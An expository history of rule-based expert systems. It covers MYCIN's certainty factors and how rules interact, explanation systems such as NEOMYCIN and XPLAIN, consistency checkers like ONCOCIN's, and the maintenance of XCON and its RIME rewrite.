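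In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott (not the John McDermott who wrote XCON) had warned about names in AI programs generally. In a passage quoted on the web page *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he says that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is assuming what he ought to prove, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implemented some part of understanding. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell has since used his phrase "wishful mnemonics" to name a common fallacy about AI.

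To apply his test to Rule 535, a programmer would replace "alcoholic" with "G0034" throughout MYCIN, including in the question to the doctor. The engine would process the rule exactly as before. The other things a doctor associates with alcoholism, such as the damage it does to the body and the ways patients conceal it, come from the doctor. This does not make the rule wrong, and a doctor who answers the original question correctly will get the intended result. But a doctor who finds the word familiar may wrongly assume that the program takes account of those other facts.

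Clancey later admitted to a mistake of this kind. In the 1970s he labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". By 1993 he thought a more accurate label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know."

### Programs that recorded the reasons

Builders can respond to these problems by writing down the reasons as well as the rules. Clancey and Reed Letsinger tried this with NEOMYCIN, a reconstruction of MYCIN for teaching. Their paper, *NEOMYCIN*, describes how they separated the diagnostic strategy from the medical facts. They wrote the strategy, without reference to any particular disease, as meta-rules, which are rules about how to use other rules.

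One meta-rule is that if a hypothesis has unusual causes, the program should pursue them. When the current hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, the program looks up the "unusual causes" listed in its medical knowledge, which include gram-negative rods, and adds them to its hypotheses. It then asks whether the patient is a compromised host before it asks about particular reasons, much as a doctor would start with the broader question. This meta-rule comes after the one for common causes, and the builders marked the order as deliberate. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, by Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, describes how the program could use its meta-rules to explain its approach as well as its individual steps.

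Clancey and Letsinger also added competing diagnoses for the infections MYCIN covered, so that GUIDON could teach students when to suspect an infection. They describe this as essentially the knowledge a person would need to use MYCIN properly. It partly fills a gap left by the meningitis test, in which every patient had the disease.

NEOMYCIN still contained some unexplained choices. Clancey concedes that its meta-rules favoured alternatives at the same level of the disease classification over more specific ones, but did not represent this preference explicitly as a strategy. The order of some other meta-rules was arbitrary because the team had no theory for deriving a better one.

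William Swartout, at MIT, started from a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous at slightly too high a dose. In 1979 he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud. They asked how it worked, why its advice was reasonable, and what the program's questions meant. One user couldn't tell whether "stable" kidney function included function that was abnormal but not changing.

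The program could translate its steps into English, but this answered only the first sort of question. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) compares such a program to someone who follows a cake recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The translations also described bookkeeping steps that the computer needed but a doctor did not.

Swartout's solution, XPLAIN, automatically wrote a new advice program from a model of the medical facts and a set of general treatment principles that he gave it. One fact was that low potassium, like digitalis, makes dangerous heart rhythms more likely. One principle was to lower a drug's dose if the patient has a condition that makes the drug more dangerous. XPLAIN recorded how it had combined the facts and principles, and used this record to answer questions. When a doctor asked why the new program needed the potassium level, XPLAIN could now cite the risk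 to the heart.

Recording the reasons also exposed an error. The old program reduced the dose for patients with myxedema, a thyroid disease, because it classed them as unusually sensitive to digitalis. When Swartout tried to express this in XPLAIN, the disease did not meet the causal requirements for a sensitivity. He consulted the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of the drug through the kidneys, so the drug accumulates in the body. The program should have accounted for the disease when calculating how fast the patient excretes the drug. The old program could list every step of its myxedema procedure in plain English, but this had not revealed the mistake.

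This is the best evidence in these studies that written reasons help people correct a system, though it is only one case, and Swartout was both the builder and the judge. XPLAIN had rebuilt major portions, but not all, of the digitalis program. It did not address confusion about what questions meant, and it could not tell a doctor how much a recommendation mattered. For example, if it advised a dose at two in the morning, it could not add that a few hours' delay would be harmless.

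Wallis and Shortliffe worked on a different problem, which was that readers need different amounts of explanation. Their prototype linked causes and effects in a network and scored each concept for complexity. Users rated their own expertise, and the program chose steps to match. A beginner who asked how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones was told only about excess calcium in the blood, and could then ask for more detail. Where the builders chose not to break a step down further, they attached a short written justification, which the program could print but not reason about.

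### What a written reason is worth

Clancey writes that he originally thought of a justification as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. By 1993 he thought that people could produce any number of rationalizations for or against a rule as circumstances changed. He preferred to call a justification a "design rationale", a record of what was wrong with the previous version, given how people had used it, and why the builders had changed it. On this view, people construct justifications to defend or improve a rule, and a convincing one does not prove that the rule is correct.

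His earlier article gave the example of teachers who told medical students that bacteria "eat" glucose, to help them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biological research discredited the explanation, but the sign remained useful. If MYCIN had stored that explanation with the rule, it would have given students a satisfying but false answer. A student who rejected the rule because the explanation was false would also have been mistaken.

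The myxedema case shows that reasons can be useful without being proofs. Swartout discovered the error because the recorded facts had to agree with a general principle, and they did not. An isolated sentence attached to a rule would not have allowed that check. But XPLAIN could test a rule only against facts someone had entered, so an error in those facts could pass into both the advice and its explanation.

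By 1993 Clancey also thought that whether a system is a "glass box" depends on how its design relates to the practices of the people who use it. He still considered the distinction between strategy, structure and support sound. But if he were starting again, he would give students the original MYCIN before building GUIDON, along with some cases that it handled well. He would then challenge them to find new cases in the clinic that it could not handle, and to explain why it failed.

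## Formal analysis of how rules interact

Clancey found the gaps in MYCIN by reading its rules and questioning the people who wrote them. Other faults come from how the engine combines rules, so the program may give a bad answer even when every rule is true and has its reason written beside it. Anyone can show this on paper, without a trial or a panel of specialists, because the engine follows an exact procedure.

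### Adding up evidence

When two rules support the same conclusion with positive certainty factors x and y, MYCIN combines them as

x + y(1 − x)

The first rule raises the conclusion's value from 0 to x, and the second adds a fraction y of the remaining distance to 1. Rules worth 0.6 and 0.7 therefore give 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.88. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total never exceeds 1.

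Suppose one rule, worth 0.6, takes a laboratory report as evidence that an infection is bacterial, and another, worth 0.7, draws the same conclusion from a ward doctor's note that copies the laboratory's finding. An expert could approve both rules. The laboratory ran only one test, so the combined support should stay at about 0.7, but the certainty-factor formula raises it to 0.88. David Heckerman's article *The Certainty-Factor Model*, from about 1990, gives a similar case. Radio, television and newspapers all report thousands of deaths at Chernobyl, and the listener then learns that all three relied on the same telephone interview. This would make a person less sure, but certainty factors give the same total whether the reports had one source or three.

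Heckerman also showed that the formula is correct if the two pieces of evidence are independent of each other, both when the conclusion is true and when it is false. He starts from the likelihood ratio λ, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. For evidence in favour, the certainty factor corresponds to (λ − 1)/λ, so 0.6 corresponds to a ratio of 2.5 and 0.7 to a ratio of 3.33. Probability theory lets us multiply the ratios of independent pieces of evidence, which gives 8.33. This converts back to exactly 0.88, which matches the formula. Barclay Adams of Massachusetts General Hospital had already shown in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (1976) that much of MYCIN's scheme was ordinary probability theory plus an assumption of independence.

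That assumption does not appear in either rule. It is about how the rules relate to each other, so a reader who wants to confirm it has to compare each rule with every other rule that bears on the same conclusion.

MYCIN's builders described several problems of this sort in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the 1984 book. Weak evidence accumulates quickly. Under the formula, ten rules worth 0.1 each give 0.65, and ten worth 0.3 each give 0.97. Splitting a rule can also change the result. If any one of three findings supports a conclusion at 0.4, a knowledge engineer might write either one rule that joins the findings with "or" or three separate rules. When a patient has all three findings, the single rule gives 0.4 and the three rules give 0.78, although the two versions mean the same thing in ordinary English.

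Early versions of MYCIN had a worse problem with evidence against a conclusion. The program totalled the evidence for and against separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. Eight or nine favourable rules might bring a conclusion to 0.999, and a single contrary rule worth 0.8 would then reduce it to 0.199. MYCIN treated anything at or below 0.2 as unknown, so one contrary rule could cancel any number of favourable ones, and this occasionally led the program to wrong conclusions. From about 1977 the group used a new formula for mixed evidence, which gives about 0.99 in the same case and required no changes to the medical rules.

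The 0.2 cutoff also made rules interact. Two rules that each support the same conclusion with a certainty factor of 0.1 combine to 0.19, which counts as unknown. A third raises the total to 0.271, and any rule that depends on that conclusion can now apply. In 1976 the group argued by email about the new meningitis rules, because Victor Yu was giving many of them certainty factors in this low range. He had adjusted numbers until they worked with the cutoff, and then kept to the resulting scale. Clancey objected that he did not expect anyone to give facts "a weighting that is independent of the entire context". Jan Aikins, another member of the group, wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without hurting the performance of Yu's rules.

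These flaws seem to have done MYCIN little harm. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper reran the ten meningitis cases from the blinded test after rounding every certainty factor to a coarser scale. With five intervals, for example, each number became 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

| Intervals on the scale | Cases with the treatment unchanged (of 10) | Cases with the list of organisms unchanged too |
|---|---|---|
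| 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 5 | 10 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 |

MYCIN recommended the same treatment in seven cases even when every number had to be 0, 0.5 or 1. Its builders attribute this to short chains of reasoning, conclusions that often depended on only one rule, and drugs that each work against many organisms. The result is good evidence that the exact numbers mattered little. It is weaker evidence about double counting, because rounding the numbers doesn't stop two rules from overlapping. And a drug's ability to work against many organisms would not protect a program that had to name a single cause. The chapter concedes that there would be reason to doubt the scheme if MYCIN had needed one best diagnosis.

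### Burglaries and earthquakes

Heckerman and Eric Horvitz, a colleague at Stanford, concluded that no numbers would solve the problem. Their 1986 paper, *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, distinguishes two meanings of "modular." Rules are syntactically modular if the program still runs after someone adds or deletes one without rewriting the others. They are semantically modular if adding or deleting one leaves the others as true as before. If-then rules are syntactically modular by design. Davis and King's well-known description of modular rules does not distinguish between the two properties.

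Purely logical rules have two properties, which Heckerman calls detachment and locality. If two lines are parallel, they do not intersect, however we learned that they are parallel (detachment) and whatever else we know (locality). Uncertain rules usually lack both properties.

A small example shows why. Suppose a house has a 1% chance of a burglary on any night and a 1% chance of an earthquake, and the two are independent. Either one sets off the alarm, and nothing else does. Over 10,000 nights we would expect:

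- a burglary and an earthquake together on 1 night
- a burglary alone on 99 nights
- an earthquake alone on 99 nights
- neither on 9,801 nights

The alarm sounds on 199 nights, and there is a burglary on 100 of them. So if the owner knows only that the alarm has sounded, the chance of a burglary is about 50%. If the radio then reports an earthquake, the earthquake explains the alarm, and the chance of a burglary falls back to 1%, because there was a burglary on only one of the 100 nights with an earthquake.

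To capture this in MYCIN's style, a knowledge engineer might add a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary, with a negative certainty factor. For evidence against a conclusion, Heckerman's conversion sets that factor to λ − 1. Once the alarm has sounded, the earthquake divides the odds of a burglary by 100, so λ is 0.01 and the factor should be −0.99. If nobody knows whether the alarm has sounded, the earthquake doesn't change the odds of a burglary, and the factor should be 0. But a rule can have only one certainty factor, and a compromise of −0.7 is wrong in both cases. When the alarm has sounded, it puts the chance of a burglary at about 23% instead of 1%. When nobody knows about the alarm, it puts the chance at 0.3% instead of 1%.

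Adding the condition that the alarm has sounded fixes the rule. This works because the example has only three facts. In *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* (1987), Heckerman and Horvitz take a slightly fuller story, in which Mr Holmes hears of the alarm from a neighbour's phone call and of the earthquake from the radio. They need seven rules, nearly one for each combination of observations. If the radio is garbled and Holmes has to infer the earthquake from many small clues, the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of clues. A reader would also struggle to recover the story from the seven rules, because none of them states that earthquakes set off alarms.

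Leaving the story as a plain chain of rules is worse. Heckerman's own version has three rules, each of them sensible: a radio report of an earthquake is evidence that one occurred (0.9998), an earthquake is evidence that the alarm has sounded (0.95), and the alarm is evidence of a burglary (0.99). MYCIN multiplies the certainty factors when one rule's conclusion is the next rule's condition, so the radio report would support a burglary at 0.94, even if nobody had heard an alarm.

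The combination formula can fail even when no causes are involved, as an example with jelly beans shows. One jar holds a black bean and a white one, a second holds two white beans, and a third holds two black. Someone picks a jar at random and draws beans from it, putting each one back. If the first bean drawn is black, its weight as evidence for the mixed jar is 0, because the chance that the jar is the mixed one remains one in three. If a black bean follows a white one, its weight is 1, because only the mixed jar can produce both colours. Heckerman and Horvitz report a general proof that the formula fails in this way whenever two or more pieces of evidence bear on three or more rival hypotheses. MYCIN's main question, the identity of an organism, had far more than three possible answers. In *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence Research*,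 Horvitz and Heckerman find the same hidden assumption in INTERNIST-1.

The proof shows that the numbers cannot be exactly right, but it doesn't show how wrong they will be, and the rounding experiment suggests that the error was tolerable in MYCIN's case. MYCIN's builders had admitted in their book that many of its rules were not modular in this sense. The analysis does undermine the idea that an expert can judge such a rule by itself. For example, an expert cannot say whether −0.7 is the right weight for an earthquake without knowing about the alarm.

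The numbers can also mislead readers, because a certainty factor measures a change in belief but most people will read it as a probability. In Heckerman's story, two neighbours report the alarm and the rules support a burglary at 0.94, which would probably lead a reader to call the police. But he also gives a full set of probabilities for the story, starting with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a burglary, and the two calls raise that chance to only about 0.16%. The rules are roughly right about the strength of the evidence, since both methods multiply the odds by about 16.

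Heckerman and Horvitz recommended belief networks, which are diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effects and a table of probabilities at each point. The alarm's table has an entry for each combination of burglary and earthquake, and the other probabilities are calculated from the tables by the laws of probability. With Heckerman's figures, the newscast lowers the chance of a burglary from 0.16% to about 0.06% if the neighbours have called, and does not change it if Holmes knows nothing about any calls. The network is also easier to maintain. If Holmes remembers that it is April Fools' Day, the builder adds one arrow and revises only the table for the phone call. A reader can check each table, but most people would have to run the network to learn what it will conclude.

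### Which rule goes first

Rules can also interact in programs without uncertainty, through conflict resolution. OPS5, a widely used language for forward-chaining programs, has two built-in procedures for conflict resolution, called LEX and MEA. Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987), in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, note that programmers could choose between the two but could not write their own.

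Under both LEX and MEA, a rule applies only once to the same facts. LEX then prefers the rule that matches the most recently added facts, comparing each rule's newest fact, then the next newest, and so on. If two rules are still tied, it prefers the more specific one, the one with more tests. MEA adds a step before these comparisons, preferring the rule whose first condition matches the most recent fact. LispWorks, whose programming tools use the same two names, also describes MEA as this extra step followed by LEX.

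Consider a shipping program with two rules:

- Rule 1: if an order is waiting for a carrier, assign it to road.
- Rule 2: if an order has gone to road, set its delivery date for two days' time.

A customer orders a machine weighing 150 kilograms. Rule 1 assigns it to road, Rule 2 sets the date, and the program stops. The company then decides that heavy goods should go by rail, and a programmer adds a third rule:

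- Rule 3: if an order is waiting for a carrier and weighs over 100 kilograms, assign it to rail.

When the same order arrives, Rules 1 and 3 both fit, and they match the same fact, so recency cannot separate them. Rule 3 wins because it makes one more test. The order goes to rail, as the company wanted. But the order is no longer waiting, so Rule 1 can no longer apply, and it has not gone to road, so Rule 2 cannot apply either. The program stops without setting a delivery date. The fault is in how the rules combine. Rule 2 is unchanged and as correct as before, and a person checking the new rule against company policy would find nothing wrong with it.

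Suppose the third rule had instead been: if a customer's note marks the goods as fragile, and the order is waiting for a carrier, assign the order to a courier. The clerk entered the note first and the order second. Both rules match the order, which is the newest fact, but the courier rule wins under LEX because it also matches the note. Under MEA, Rule 1 wins and the goods go by road, because its first condition matches the order, while the courier rule's first condition matches the older note. Swapping the courier rule's two conditions doesn't change its logic, but the goods then go by courier under MEA. The order of conditions, which in MYCIN determined what the program asked, here determines what it does.

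Programmers often relied on the preference for specific rules, which is a convenient way to write exceptions. Brachman and Levesque (2005) illustrate it in their teaching slides with one rule that birds can fly and others that penguins, and birds weighing over 100, cannot. The first rule is false on its own, and it works as a default only because the engine chooses a more specific rule when one fits. So a person who understands the rule's wording still has to know the conflict resolution procedure and the rest of the rule base to know what the rule does.

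Lindenmayer and colleagues wanted to tell a maintenance programmer which rules a change might affect. Their program, also in OPS5, turned astronomers' descriptions of their observations into detailed instructions for scheduling the telescope. They link one rule to another if the first can add a fact that the second requires. If Rule A adds a fact that Rules B and C require, a new rule that deletes that fact may stop B and C from applying, but it would not affect A. The analysis finds every rule that a change could affect directly, whatever the data, but not which of them it will affect in a given case. In 1987 they had not yet built the tool, and they gave no figures for how tightly linked their own rules were.

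Another approach is to have the programmer state how the program should choose, instead of leaving the decision to the hidden procedure. In the system described in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991), the programmer specifies for each task how to choose among the methods that fit, such as using the most specific one or all of them. The paper argues that this makes rules more predictable, which is plausible because the choice is at least written where a reader can see it. In the shipping program, a reader could see that Rule 3 takes precedence over Rule 1, but the delivery date would still be missing.

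### How many cases there are

Checking every case by hand becomes impractical as the number of conditions grows. A rule base that depends on 20 yes/no conditions has 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible cases. A person checking one case a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need almost nine years.

Comparing rules in pairs looks more promising for a small rule base, but it takes too long for a large one. XCON eventually had 6,200 rules, according to Yen and colleagues, which makes about 19.2 million pairs (6,200 × 6,199 / 2). Comparing them all at the same speed would take 160 years. Comparing pairs is also not enough, because the missing delivery date involved three rules, and 6,200 rules contain about 39.7 billion groups of three.

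These totals are upper limits. Most pairs of rules do not interact, and a programmer who knows the system will look only at the likely ones. McDermott counted about three different rules that could follow any given rule in the early XCON, which suggests that there were few real links between rules. But the reader still has to find out which pairs matter, and cannot do so by reading one rule at a time. A good design reduces the work by dividing the rules into groups that cannot affect one another. Twenty conditions in ten separate pairs have only 40 cases to check, four for each pair.

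### Letting a program do the checking

Computers are good at analyzing how rules interact. In *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe describe a program that checked the rules of ONCOCIN, a system that advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic on patients in experimental drug trials. Each trial had a written plan that set out the treatment and when to change it. The three built the checker while the rule base was still growing, partly because even hundreds of test cases could rarely guarantee that a rule base was free of errors.

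The checker groups the rules that decide the same thing in the same situation, such as the dose of one drug in one combination of drugs. It lists the conditions each group's rules use, makes a table with a row for every combination of their values, and marks which rules apply in each row. It then looks for four kinds of anomaly.

| Anomaly | What it means | Is it an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Two rules apply in the same case and give different results | Always |
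| Redundancy | Two rules apply in the same case and give the same result | Not always. It may do no harm until someone edits one rule and forgets the other, but with certainty factors the evidence counts twice |
| Subsumption | Two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions | Not always. The expert may have meant the narrower rule to add some weight |
| Missing rule | No rule applies to some combination of conditions | Not always. Some combinations cannot occur, such as a pregnant man |

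In the worked example, someone had just added one rule and deleted another. The rules set the reduced dose of the drug cytoxan using three yes-or-no conditions, which give a table of eight rows: whether the patient's blood counts were good enough for a full dose, whether this was the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it was the first cycle after heavy radiation. The checker found one pair of redundant rules, one pair in conflict, and two rows with no rule. Rules 76 and 80 also give different doses in the same row, but Rule 76 was a default that ONCOCIN would use only if the ordinary rules failed. The checker took account of how ONCOCIN chose between rules, so it correctly reported no conflict between these two. A checker that looked only at the rules' text would have raised a false alarm.

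Suwa and colleagues report that regular runs of their checker suggested rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. The checker also found conflicts and redundancies, usually because someone had entered a rule under the wrong situation. Once, it proposed a rule for a combination of conditions that made no sense, and in discussing it the team realised that several yes/no conditions were really different values of a single variable. The checker was useful, but they don't report how many errors it found or missed, so we can't tell how thorough it was. They also found that, although each rule was readable on its own, both the specialists and the programmers understood the rules much more easily in tables that showed what several of them did together.

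Later tools detected more kinds of anomaly. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* (1985) and *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (1987) describe CHECK, a program for rule bases written with Lockheed's expert system software. Besides the four anomalies above, CHECK detected unnecessary conditions, circular chains in which a rule's conclusion eventually leads back to its own condition, clauses that the reasoning could never reach, and clauses that led nowhere. It also charted which rules depended on which.

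ONCOCIN was easier to check than MYCIN because it worked with certain facts and stopped at the first rule that succeeded. Each case therefore fell in exactly one row of a table, and Suwa and colleagues point out that this would not hold in a system that reached uncertain conclusions. A redundancy check would catch two rules with identical conditions, but if one rule used a laboratory report and another used the doctor's copy of it, the two would look like different evidence unless someone told the checker that one came from the other.

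### What a proof covers

If a checker of this kind finds no problems, it has proved that no two rules contradict each other and that every combination of the listed conditions has a rule. This holds even for combinations that nobody has thought of or tested.

Formal analysis of how rules interact does not show that the rules are true. If someone types 57% instead of 75% in a dosing rule, the table can still pass every check. The Babylonian rule that a man who treads on a lizard will defeat his adversary would also pass if paired with a rule that a man who has not trodden on one will lose. The two rules have no conflict, redundancy, subsumption or gap.

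The check also does not show that the listed conditions are enough, because the checker builds its table from the conditions the rules already mention. MYCIN's rules never mentioned dehydration, so a table of them would have no column for it, and the cholera patient would fall into a row that a rule already covers. ONCOCIN's checker could propose a missing rule, but only someone who knew medicine could identify a missing condition.

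Even so, the best argument for writing a system in symbols is that a machine can prove things about it. A computer that checks a million cases a second would finish in one second the million cases that would take a person nine years. A computer can check for more than contradictions and gaps. The shipping company could ask whether every order ends up with a delivery date, and a program that tried one order on each side of 100 kilograms would find that the heavier one does not. A hospital could ask whether any chain of rules can lead to tetracycline for a young child. A proof that none can would be a stronger guarantee than any number of successful consultations, because it would also cover future patients.

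This advantage comes from the rules being exact and depends little on their being readable. Replacing "alcoholic" with "G0034" throughout MYCIN would make the rules much harder to understand, but every such proof would still hold. People still need to read the rules to decide which properties are worth proving and to check that the rules match what the expert meant, because a proof applies to the rules as typed, including any mistakes made in encoding the expert's words. For example, a checker could prove that MYCIN enforces its age limit for tetracycline, but not that someone typed the right age.

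## The maintenance record of XCON and other rule bases

A proof about a set of rules holds only until someone changes the rules. XCON, the program that configured Digital Equipment Corporation's computers, had maintainers who changed its rules constantly. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that in seven years the program had grown to 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. They call its performance satisfactory but say it was becoming harder to change.

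### From a prototype to 6,200 rules

John McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981) is a frank history of XCON's early years. His prototype of April 1979 had about 250 rules and took about three person-months to write. He guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed, and suggested that an adequate version would take four or five months. "Somehow", he writes, this became a commitment to deliver a program by the end of September. It had to configure at least 75% of its orders correctly, and people had to be able to extend it easily to handle the rest. He met the deadline with a day and a half to spare, but the program now had about 750 rules, because special situations had needed twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

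XCON had taken a little less than one person-year of work by the time it passed its test on 50 orders that autumn. McDermott had called its early results consistently adequate, but he wrote in his history that from May to December 1980 staff at Digital's plants filed problem reports on about 40% of the orders it processed. The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong component descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules, mistakes in typing the order, and false alarms. If each reported order had one problem, then about 24% of orders exposed a fault in XCON's rules or component descriptions, and about 16% a fault in the rules alone. Many people were disturbed, because they had expected at least 90% of the configurations to be right soon after the test. McDermott's explanation was that the program had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

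One complaint that July was about incomplete orders, not a faulty rule. When an order lacked a necessary part, XCON added it, which was one of the main reasons for building the program. But a plant that received an incomplete order assembled what it could without adding parts, then asked the customer whether to supply the missing parts or ship the leftover ones as spares. About 20% of orders were incomplete, and XCON's diagrams for those orders were useless for assembly. McDermott and two colleagues changed the program to configure such orders a second time without the additions. Anyone who read the rules could have seen exactly what XCON would do with an incomplete order, but only someone who knew the plant's routine could have seen that this was wrong.

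The program improved as its maintainers corrected it. According to commonly cited figures, it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with 95 to 98% accuracy. Estimates of its savings vary more. One widely repeated figure is $25 million a year, from faster assembly and from giving customers fewer free parts to make up for technicians' errors. Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* puts the saving at $40 million a year by 1986. Either sum is far more than a large maintenance staff would have cost.

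In 1980 Digital planned a group of 12 people to support XCON: a manager, three people to collect data on components, five to maintain and develop the program, and three to organise its use. A year later the group had 15 people, according to McDermott and Steele's *Extending a Knowledge-Based System to Deal with Ad Hoc Constraints*. In *R1 And Beyond*, Polit, a member of Digital's staff, says that few of the group were expert in AI and none knew the language McDermott had written the program in. They needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could take over. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital eventually set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship to train people for this kind of work.

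The figures for 1982 and November 1983 in this table come from Bachant and McDermott's 1984 follow-up, *R1 Revisited*, as reported in Kube-Dojo's unsigned online history, *The Rule-Based Fortune*.

| Date | Rules | State of the program | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | Prototype for simple VAX-11/780 orders | McDermott |
| September 1979 | about 750 | Ready for the test on 50 orders | McDermott |
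| June 1980 | about 500 | Rewritten in a newer language | McDermott |
| December 1980 | about 850 | In use at all Digital's US assembly plants | McDermott |
| 1982 | about 2,000 | Extended to more types of computer | Kube-Dojo |
| 1983 | 2,500 | Configuring all VAX-11 computers made in the US | Polit |
| November 1983 | about 3,300 | Covering every Digital system sold in significant volume, with 5,500 component descriptions | Kube-Dojo |
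| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules changing each year | Soloway and colleagues |

The count of 772 rules in McDermott's 1980 papers is not directly comparable with the others in this series, because it describes the older version, which was still in service while his team finished the new one. The two figures for 1983 differ by more than a few months of growth would probably explain, and they may be counts of different things.

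### The first rewrite

The number of rules fell in 1980 because a team at Carnegie Mellon rewrote the program in OPS5, which had replaced the older language, OPS4. The rewrite took about four person-months. A simple translation would have taken a few weeks, but McDermott thought the program needed more because, during its rapid growth, it had acquired redundant rules, clusters of rules where one general rule would do, and roundabout ways of doing easy things. The team removed about 100 rules that tested whether a subtask was complete, 50 that fetched data, and 150 by simplifying and generalising better. It added about 50, some for new functions and some to replace ordinary program code.

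McDermott was surprised that the new version was so much smaller. He concluded that people have to build such programs bit by bit, because experts notice what is missing only when they see a mistake. But he also concluded that this tends to leave a knowledge base "convoluted" and harder for a human maintainer to understand. A rewrite could make it intelligible again once most of the knowledge was in, and he expected XCON to need more than one.

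McDermott's other remarks from this period are more optimistic. In April 1980 he described refining and extending a rule-based system as "quite easy". The best evidence for this is his work with Barbara Steele on customers' special requests. XCON had assumed typical use, but some customers wanted, for example, space left in a cabinet for boards they would add later. McDermott and Steele wrote 87 new rules that took over when such a request became relevant, changed the state of the configuration, and then let the ordinary rules continue. They had to alter about 20 of the roughly 670 older rules.

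That is an impressive result for a change that could affect almost any part of the task. McDermott and Steele say this is because each rule defines exactly the situations in which it applies, so there are "no necessary interdependencies" among the rules. But they added conditions to the 20 rules because the old rules would otherwise have kept the new ones from firing, so some rules did depend on what others were about to do. Twenty such rules out of 670 are easy to deal with for someone who wrote most of the program.

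### What a maintainer had to know

In his April 1980 report McDermott prints a sample rule called DISTRIBUTE-MB-DEVICES-3. It deals with massbuses, the channels that link disk and tape drives to the processor. In paraphrase, the rule applies when the current subtask is distributing devices among the massbuses and:

- a disk drive with one port has no massbus yet
- no disk drive with two ports is still waiting for one
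- the program knows how many devices each massbus should support
- some massbus already has a disk drive and should take more
- the program knows what type of cable would connect the drive to the device before it.

It then assigns the drive to that massbus.

A newcomer could understand this rule in a few minutes, but would need to know several things it leaves out to change it safely. For example, drives with two ports should come before single-port drives on a massbus, and the condition about two-port drives makes the single-port drives wait. McDermott explains this elsewhere in the report, but not in the rule. Like the age limit in MYCIN's Rule 535, the condition controls the order of work. If a maintainer deleted it as irrelevant, the program might still give every drive a massbus but put some of them in the wrong order.

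This rule also depends on the number of devices that each massbus should support. Before XCON could calculate that number, it had to attach the secondary tape drives to their master drives and allocate space in the cabinets. A person who altered one of those earlier steps could change what the rule did without looking at it.

The most important thing missing is how the subtask ends. Each of XCON's subtasks had a closing rule, whose only condition was that the subtask was the current one. The engine preferred more specific rules, so the closing rule applied only when no other rule in the subtask did. Suppose Digital introduces a new disk drive and someone forgets to enter its cable type. The sample rule cannot apply to that drive. Unless another rule covers the case, the closing rule applies and XCON goes on to the next subtask, leaving the drive unconnected. Both rules are correct, and nobody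 would think of checking the closing rule.

Rule names could also mislead a maintainer. Despite its name, PUT-UB-MODULE-6, another of McDermott's sample rules, only starts a different subtask, which checks whether the cabinet has enough panel space for a multiplexer (a device that connects many terminals). Other rules handle the case where the space is too small, for example by trying a different module or adding a cabinet.

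The division into subtasks limited the damage, since a person working on massbuses could usually ignore the rules for laying out cables. But one of the six main subtasks, putting boxes in the cabinets and modules in the boxes, already had 256 rules in 1980. It was also the only subtask in which XCON sometimes had to try several arrangements before finding an acceptable one.

In 1987, changing half of XCON's 6,200 rules in a year meant about 3,100 changes, or 12 every working day. That would be manageable if each change involved only the rule in question. If each one required somebody to work out the purpose of a condition or the source of a number, the work would soon exceed what one person could keep in mind. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, by Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, who built a similar program at AT&T, notes that Digital's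 product knowledge was too complex for one person to maintain, so Digital divided the rules into modules in which different people could specialise. Yen and colleagues, writing from outside Digital, call XCON's upkeep a "nightmare" and trace much of the difficulty to rules whose function is not stated.

### RIME

Digital responded with a new rule language called RIME, short for "R1's Implicit Made Explicit" (R1 was McDermott's name for XCON). *The Taming of R1*, a 1986 article by van de Brug, Bachant and McDermott, describes the thinking behind it. RIME kept if-then rules but required the programmer to assign each one to an area of the task and to a step in a named method for carrying it out. In the main method, some rules proposed actions, others eliminated the poor ones, and others carried out the remaining one and checked whether the subtask was complete.

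A method like this would split up the sample rule in the massbus example. One rule would propose assigning a waiting drive, whatever its type. Another would set aside any single-port drive while a dual-port drive was waiting, and because it belonged to the eliminating step, a maintainer would know at once that it was about the order of work. A separate rule would check whether every drive had a massbus, so an incomplete subtask would no longer look the same as a finished one. Adding this check would reverse a decision made in the 1980 rewrite, which removed the rules that tested whether a subtask was complete, because they did nothing useful in the program at the time.

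By developing RIME, XCON's builders in effect admitted that readable rules had not been enough. Clancey had already tried much the same remedy in NEOMYCIN, his reconstruction of MYCIN.

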